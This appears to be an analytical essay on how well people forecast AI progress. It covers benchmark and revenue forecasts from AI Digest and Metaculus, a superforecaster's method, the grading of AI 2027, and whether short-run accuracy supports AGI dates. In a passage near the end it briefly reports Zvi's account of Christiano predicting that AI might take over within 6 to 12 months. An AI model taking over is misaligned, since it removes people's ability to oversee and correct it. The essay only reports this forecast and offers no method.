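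The same habit can produce large errors when a quantity grows quickly. If AI can complete one-hour tasks in January and that length doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours a year later. Suppose a cautious forecaster starts by predicting 1.5 hours for the end of the year and raises her forecast by 10% each month. After six months, her year-end forecast is 2.7 hours, although AI can already manage 2.8. Someone who had predicted eight hours from the start would not have needed to update at all.

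The problem in this example is the starting forecast. Atanasov and colleagues found that the advantage of people who made small updates came from more accurate initial forecasts. Small updates may therefore be mostly a sign that someone's first forecast was accurate. A person who starts with a bad forecast and makes only small updates will stay wrong for longer.

AI news also tends to come in large jumps. OpenAI announced o3's much higher score on FrontierMath while a survey was collecting forecasts of the best score at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The large change overshot slightly but still brought the median closer to the actual score.

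Prieto mentions an analysis of Metaculus questions about AI, which found that forecasts were less accurate on questions with more updates. Forecasters may have updated more often on the questions that were hardest to predict. The analysis doesn't contradict Atanasov and colleagues, who compared people rather than questions.

### A superforecaster works through two questions

Dan Mayland is a professional superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030.

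He began with the question's wording, which defined a driverless car by an engineering standard, and checked whether the standard's definition had been stable. He then looked at the starting figure, 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. That figure covered only Waymo, which publishes good data, and he considered whether Tesla, Uber and others would report theirs as openly.

Next he read about Waymo's history and how quickly other technologies had spread. New technologies often grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off, and he thought driverless cars were near the start of the fast phase. He estimated from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis that driverless cars' share of trips was doubling every year.

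He then did a *pre-mortem*, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. It could be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned many existing cars into driverless taxis, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. His final figures were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, while the panel's median AI expert predicted 7.3% for 2027.

Simple arithmetic reproduces all three numbers:

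| Year | Share if it doubles yearly | Share if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.81% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| 2028 | 4.3% | 22% |
| 2029 | 8.6% | 66% |
| 2030 | 17.3% | Over 100% |

After considering reasons to go higher and lower, Mayland made a forecast exactly on the trend line. The experts may not have calculated their answers this way, but their median implies that the share will triple each year. Mayland thought they had paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles. The forecasts therefore differ in their growth rates, and a small difference in that rate changes the result a lot. For example, one year without growth would halve Mayland's forecast for 2030.

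He moved much further from his starting point when estimating the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one.

Mayland looked up the institute's rules. It recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He gave only a 2% chance that a solution would count by the end of 2027, because it would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Someone could have been right about AI's mathematical ability and still badly wrong about the question, because even a correct proof published in late 2026 would not count before late 2028.

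His base rate for the later dates was also low. He estimated that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and only one had been solved. At that rate of one solution per 700 "problem-years", the chance that at least one of the six remaining problems would be solved in any five-year period was about 4%. But his forecast was 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The biggest reason for the increase was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide how far to trust him. He also considered how fast AI was improving, and reminded himself that problems that are hard for people may not be hard for machines.

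The panel's AI experts and superforecasters both gave medians of about 20% for 2030. Mayland suspected that many of them hadn't seen Hassabis's statement. His reasoning is careful, but care doesn't settle how much weight a superforecaster should give a company's claims, and on this question that judgement mattered more than the base rate. *2025 in AI predictions* records a less cautious forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, though none did.

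### Two sets of questions on Metaculus

A contest only about AI should show more directly who forecasts AI well. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, whose benchmark forecasts were too low, had a smaller predecessor in late 2019 and early 2020, in which the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts.

On questions that asked for a number, the average logarithmic score was 1.766 in the predecessor tournament and 0.701 in the later one. Higher scores are better, and a forecast spread evenly over a question's allowed range scores zero. If the logarithms are natural, the earlier group typically put nearly six times as much probability near the right answer as an even spread would, and the later group put about twice as much.

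The two groups answered different questions, and the earlier average is based on only 11 of them, so this is weaker evidence for combining good forecasters with AI experts than it seems.

The score also depends on the range of answers the organisers allow. Suppose the true answer is 50 and a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 60. If answers can range from 0 to 100, her density near 50 is five times that of an even spread over the whole range, so she scores 1.6. If they can range from 0 to 300, the same forecast scores 2.7. The difference of 1.1 is as large as the gap between the two groups.

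The later tournament's forecasts had a clear weakness, which forecasters could have corrected simply by giving wider ranges. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

### AI Digest's yearly surveys

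AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran its first forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports a final sample of 421 people. Epoch AI says most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. About 73% had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. The respondents are best described as junior AI experts and interested members of the public.

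The next table shows what they expected for the end of 2025. The starting values for SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's claims for o3, which early respondents didn't know about.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
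| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule in every row except the last. Its accuracy on benchmarks suggests that people who follow AI closely no longer have the strong bias of 2021 and 2022.

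Prieto found that forecasts were too low on benchmarks and slightly too high on economic measures. In this survey the pattern partly reversed, with respondents overestimating SWE-Bench Verified and greatly underestimating revenue. A forecaster who had learned only to raise benchmark forecasts and lower economic ones would have made both errors worse.

The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and about $6.4 billion would have been better. Many respondents said they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold. Even from $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

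On Cybench, respondents often ignored the existing trend and argued in general terms that the benchmark was hard. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. On RE-Bench, some predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. They could have avoided that mistake by reading the background information in the survey.

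People could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. The benchmark ranges were therefore about the right width overall, although five benchmarks in one year are limited evidence.

Respondents did less well on the survey's yes-or-no questions, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. One question could not be settled because OpenAI dropped the category. On the other three, the median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

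The top of the ranking contained people with different backgrounds:

| Forecaster | Background | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Researcher on AI forecasting | 3rd |
| Jonas Vollmer | AI Futures Project | 10th |
| Peter Wildeford | Successful general forecaster | 14th |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | 16th |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | 41st |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of the project's staff among 413 forecasters. Kokotajlo ranked 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. This comparison is fairer than the full ranking because later respondents had seen o3's scores.

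The project's three named forecasters all did especially well on Cybench and on public concern about AI. Vollmer did worst on SWE-Bench Verified, while Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case, they overestimated progress. Their colleague Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and resolved the questions.

Only ten questions could be settled, so luck must have affected these ranks a lot. Mellers and colleagues found that the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions remained far apart for the rest of the tournament, but averages over 100 people are much more stable than one person's rank. AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers all of 2026, so it can't yet show who does well in both.

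### People with records on AI

Cotra has published a detailed account of her errors in Planned Obsolescence. She writes that her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion when the survey's result was about $30.5 billion. She could still come third because almost everyone else made a similar mistake.

Her forecasts for 2026 show a useful way to allow for fast growth. Her median for the three companies' revenue was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The upper figure is much further from the median than the lower one, which makes sense for a quantity that grows by multiplication, because doubling $110 billion adds twice as much as halving it subtracts.

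She also gave AI about an 80% chance of becoming able to do each of five tasks during 2026, such as solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She therefore expected about four of the five predictions to come true.

Kokotajlo's reputation comes mainly from a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got almost everything right, but notes some exceptions. He expected the US to restrict exports of AI chips in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

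This is an impressive record for a five-year scenario, but it's hard to score. A scenario makes many claims of varying importance, usually without probabilities, and a friendly judge can choose which ones matter. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks that second scenario more systematically by comparing its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It finds that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

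The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s predictions varied considerably by topic. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's value reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but AI sped up research less than predicted.

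Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, but they used a less flattering method than they could have, giving each topic equal weight. Weighting every prediction equally would have given an average pace of 75%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

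The scenario was also more specific than a forecast needs to be. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true. The grading therefore compares progress with one fairly central story and doesn't show how accurate each author's probabilities were.

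Lifland has one of the strongest records in general forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to Longterm Wiki, his team, Samotsvety, won that competition in 2020, 2021 and 2022, when it had other names. Yet his 2021 forecast for MATH was wrong by a large margin, and it was further from the result than the forecast of the group Steinhardt commissioned.

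Wildeford won a general forecasting contest with 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, and did well in AI Digest's survey. But he also studies AI policy, so his success doesn't show that general forecasting skill is enough to forecast AI well.

### Whether knowledge of AI makes the difference

Nearly all these people have both forecasting experience and a strong interest in AI. None of these contests compared people who forecast equally well on other subjects but differ in how much they know about AI, so the results can't be used to measure the effect of AI knowledge.

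Mellers and colleagues came closest to such a test, using knowledge of world politics. With reasoning ability, open-mindedness, training and teamwork held constant, people whose political knowledge was one standard deviation higher had Brier scores about 0.15 standard deviations lower (more accurate). The effect of reasoning ability was only slightly larger, at 0.18.

Subject knowledge might matter more for AI, where even specialists can lose track of what current systems can do, though it might matter less once organisers give everyone the latest scores. An experiment could test this by giving a group of superforecasters the same current scores and briefing a random half of them on scaling laws and recent methods. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the briefing.

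### A procedure for one benchmark question

A forecaster can combine several kinds of knowledge in one forecast without waiting for that experiment. Suppose she wants to predict whether the best AI score on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 programming problems will reach 75% within a year. The best score was 20% a year ago and is 40% now.

She should first ask a competitive programmer to check the problems and the rules. The programmer finds that ten problems have faulty tests, which reject every correct solution. The highest possible score is therefore 90%, so a score of 75% would mean solving 83% of the solvable problems. The programmer should also check whether AI may use tools or make several attempts.

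The second step is to extend the trend. The easiest way to fit an S-shaped curve is to work with odds. AI went from solving 20 of the 90 valid problems to solving 40, so its odds of success grew 2.8-fold, from 20:70 (0.29) to 40:50 (0.8). Another year at that rate would give odds of 2.24, which means 69% of the valid problems and an overall score of 62%.

The trend falls short of 75%, so the third step is to estimate how often AI does that much better than expected. For a score of 75%, the odds on the valid problems would have to be 75:15, or 5, which is 2.2 times the forecast. AI Digest's 2025 survey provides a small base rate for such surprises:

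| Benchmark | Odds implied by forecast | Odds implied by result | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 7.3 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| OSWorld | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Cybench | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Only one of the four cases, Cybench, beat its forecast by a factor of more than 2.2, so the forecaster starts with a probability of 25%. Four cases are far too few, and she should collect more if she can. But she shouldn't add the 2022 MATH result on its own. Its odds were about seven times the forecast, and people remember it because it was so surprising. Picking memorable cases would make surprises seem too common.

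The fourth step is to average her forecast with other people's. She asks a superforecaster and an AI expert to write down their probabilities before they see hers. The superforecaster says 20%. The AI expert says 45%, because several companies have just started using a new training method. She submits the mean of the three forecasts, which is 30%.

If a new model scores 60% three months later, she should repeat the calculation instead of adding a few points. The odds on the valid problems are now 60:30, or 2. Nine more months at the old rate would bring them to 4.3 and the overall score to 73%. To reach 75%, the odds would have to be only 1.2 times higher than that forecast. AI beat the forecast by at least that much on two of the four benchmarks, so she should raise her probability of reaching 75% from 25% to about 50% in a single step.

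## Whether a good short-run record supports an AGI date

Predicting benchmarks may have little to do with predicting AGI, and only one study has directly tested a connection of this kind. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts next year's score on that programming benchmark, does equally well on several others, and also expects AGI by 2032. Many people would give her AGI date more weight because of her record on benchmarks.

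### What the inference assumes

A short-run record can support one AGI timeline over another only if people with different timelines also made different short-run forecasts. Say Ana gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 10%. If both predict the same benchmark scores by extending the same trend, their records will be equally good and won't help anyone judge whose AGI forecast is better.

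Now suppose they disagree about next year. Ana gives a 60% chance to a result that Ben gives 40%, and it happens. Someone who had trusted them equally should put 60% of their trust in Ana, which raises their own probability of AGI by 2035 from 35% to 40%. Ten independent results like this would raise Ana's share of the trust to 98%, but benchmark scores tend to rise together and so aren't independent.

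Even this small shift assumes that the two kinds of forecast use the same skill. Predicting next year's score mostly requires knowing the current score and choosing a sensible rate of change. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires judging how much further AI has to go, and nobody has had feedback on such judgments. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long-range forecasts or events unlike those they have forecast before.

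The inference also assumes that benchmarks track general ability. The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon this would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The predicted date depends heavily on the horizon chosen. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in a little over a year, a working year (2,000 hours) in 28 months, and ten working years in 41 months.

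Finally, the trend has to continue. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests the trend may already have changed. Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI down, and skill at predicting benchmarks gives no special insight into whether they will.

### The one direct test

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted its 2022 tournament to show whether people who forecast accurately in the short run have different views about the long run. Once 38 questions had resolved, it divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

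The test could easily have missed a real connection, because luck affects a score from 38 questions and weakens any correlation with it. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and that skill had a true correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, this is about the smallest correlation that counts as significant, so the test would miss it roughly half the time.

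The scores were also a weak measure of skill at forecasting AI, since most of the questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Someone who gives low probabilities to everything does well on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events and will also give low estimates of catastrophe, even without insight into either. The same habit led to bad scores on the AI benchmarks, so these effects may have partly cancelled out.

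The larger problem for anyone interested in timelines is that the institute compared accuracy with beliefs about AGI's risk, not its date. One person may expect AGI by 2030 and think it will be safe, while another expects it in 2080 and thinks it will probably be a disaster. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk would therefore not have shown whose dates to trust.

The organisers couldn't wait for outcomes on questions about the distant future, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. But people can predict the consensus well even when it is wrong.

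### Good records, different dates

Participants in the tournament also gave the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar compares their answers with forecasts by Samotsvety, Lifland's prize-winning team.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts of all kinds, October 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
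| AI experts, October 2022 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety both had outstanding short-run records, but the superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 1% and Samotsvety put it at 31%. Some of the gap arose because Samotsvety answered after the release of ChatGPT and defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding test of imitating a person who has access to experts. Still, someone who wanted to follow the forecasters with the best records would have had to choose between these two estimates.

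The 9% comes from only five AI experts, so one person changing their mind can have a large effect. Their forecasts on this question also spread further apart during the tournament, while the superforecasters' moved closer together.

The question resolves in 2030, but it may provide very little evidence about which group forecasts better. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the AI experts will have given that outcome a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so someone who trusted the groups equally should move to 90% trust in the AI experts. If he doesn't, which both groups think is much more likely, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the AI experts 91%, so trust in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%.

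### How wording changes the date

The tournament's participants gave contradictory answers when the organisers changed the wording. In a follow-up survey, 23 AI experts gave a median 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak. When the same survey asked about such a year by 2100 without mentioning AI, the AI experts' median was 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should have been at least as high.

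Superforecasters gave similarly inconsistent answers about AGI. About 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072).

The best-known wording effect comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace began in 2016. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The other question, which follows several on particular jobs, is about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the researchers expected a 50% chance of each.

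| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first row comes from Alexander. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

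Slow adoption by businesses can't easily explain the gap, because the occupation question is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey noticed this too, as Zvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. Perhaps people find full automation harder to imagine when they have just thought about surgeons or truck drivers than when they think about "tasks" in general.

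Smaller changes in format also matter. Alexander gives an example about AI image recognition from the 2016 survey. The researchers said 2020 when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but they still said 50% when asked for the chance for 2026.

A good record of predicting benchmark results wouldn't show which of these answers to use. If an AI researcher predicted every result correctly but answered 2042 to one question and 2098 to the other, her record would support both dates equally.

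### Current timelines

Published timelines differ in what they predict as well as when they predict it:

| Who and when | What has to happen | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
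| Metaculus, July 2026, easier question | AI passes an imitation test and a college entrance exam, and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, harder question | AI passes an imitation test, answers expert questions and assembles a Lego set | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers replace human ones at a leading company | 2027 |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's own list of questions, and the descriptions are abbreviated from Alexander's.

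The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts a system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI researchers' definition is stricter in some ways, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet their date is eight years earlier, so the definitions can't fully explain why the dates differ.

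The panel's dates also look earlier than they are, because they assume that the panel will agree before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057.

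The AI researchers' answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the people it invited responded, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used for its invitation list. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may also attract too many people who are optimistic about the field.

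Metaculus comes closest to putting the inference into practice, since it gives more weight to users who have been right before, but its AGI dates haven't been stable. Alexander reports that the forecast on the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, and then rose again. It dropped sharply in April 2022 when Google described PaLM, a larger language model that mainly confirmed existing scaling laws. Writing in 2023, he calculated that if that year's forecast was right, the one from three years earlier had been 25 years off.

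Several prominent forecasts have moved much earlier since October 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines only slightly, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This milestone is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

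Paul Christiano and Zvi also reacted to the same report. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes Christiano as predicting very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano had earlier given AI less than an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were changing forecasts they should have changed months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving.

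Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also moved his AGI date. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and most recently 2028 or 2029. He admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat his dates purely as forecasts.

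In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said AGI is already here, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). To count as AGI in the poll, a system only had to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

### What would change each group's mind

Short-run results can help settle disagreements about AGI only if people agree on which results matter. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters about this. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, so they were closer to trend forecasters than to typical AI researchers.

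The main question was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. Participants gave the chance that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power.

The participants then answered again, supposing that AI had reached various levels of ability:

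| Supposed evidence | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI does better than people on RE-Bench's day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement would disappear, because the superforecasters' odds would rise about 2.5-fold while the experts' would hardly change. High RE-Bench scores would change neither group's mind, because many participants already expected AI to do that well by 2027. Correctly predicting those scores would therefore improve a forecaster's record without giving the other group a reason to change its view.

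The groups disagreed much more about what faster progress would do to the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI, while the superforecasters disagreed about that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects.

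With so few participants, one or two people could change these medians substantially. METR also saw signs that some had interpreted the questions differently.

METR's later estimate for Anthropic doesn't settle the pilot's main question, because it covers one company and uses a different baseline. But a doubling of the pace by late 2026 makes the superforecasters' 8% look low.

### Forecasters who keep missing in one direction

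Even if short-run records can't identify the best timeline, one could still argue that they might rule out forecasters who keep making the same mistake. Superforecasters underestimated progress on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and Todd found that they did so again in the 18 months he examined. If people repeatedly expect AI to take longer than it does, their AGI dates are probably too late as well.

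It is hard to know how much to correct these forecasts. The panel's date of 2050 is 24 years away. If its experts expect progress to take twice as long as it does, the corrected date is 2038, and if they expect it to take four times as long, the date is 2032. Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as company leaders say would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine, or roughly 2028 to 2035. Nobody knows whether a correction that worked over months also works over decades.

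A group's past errors may not show which way it will be wrong next. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early as often as too late. But the researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 gave dates that were far too late for several milestones.

*AI 2027* shows how correcting for errors in one direction can lead to errors in the other. Progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario, which could have led a reader to push all their dates back. Shortly afterwards, METR's estimate suggested that AI was speeding up research ahead of the scenario's schedule. A year of errors in one direction is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a forecaster.

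Alexander noticed that people on both sides assume their opponents are biased and they themselves are not. Zvi goes further and says past failed predictions are not what matters. That seems right for people who have found and corrected the cause of their errors, as Steinhardt did after underestimating progress on the MATH benchmark, but it is less convincing for people who give the same reasons after those reasons have failed.

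A failed forecast should count most against a timeline that depended on it. Suppose someone expects AGI after 2060 because she thinks AI won't do original mathematics before 2040. A clear case of original mathematics by an AI in 2026 would remove her reason for the date, but it would hardly matter if her reason were that robots are improving slowly. Forecasters could make their timelines much easier to test by saying in advance which results would change them, and by how much.

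In 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to re-examine whether accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risk. By then it will have results for forecasts made five to eight years ahead, which should be a better guide to long-range skill than the first 38 questions. Those results will come about three years after 2027, too late to help if the AI Futures Project's forecast for that year is right.
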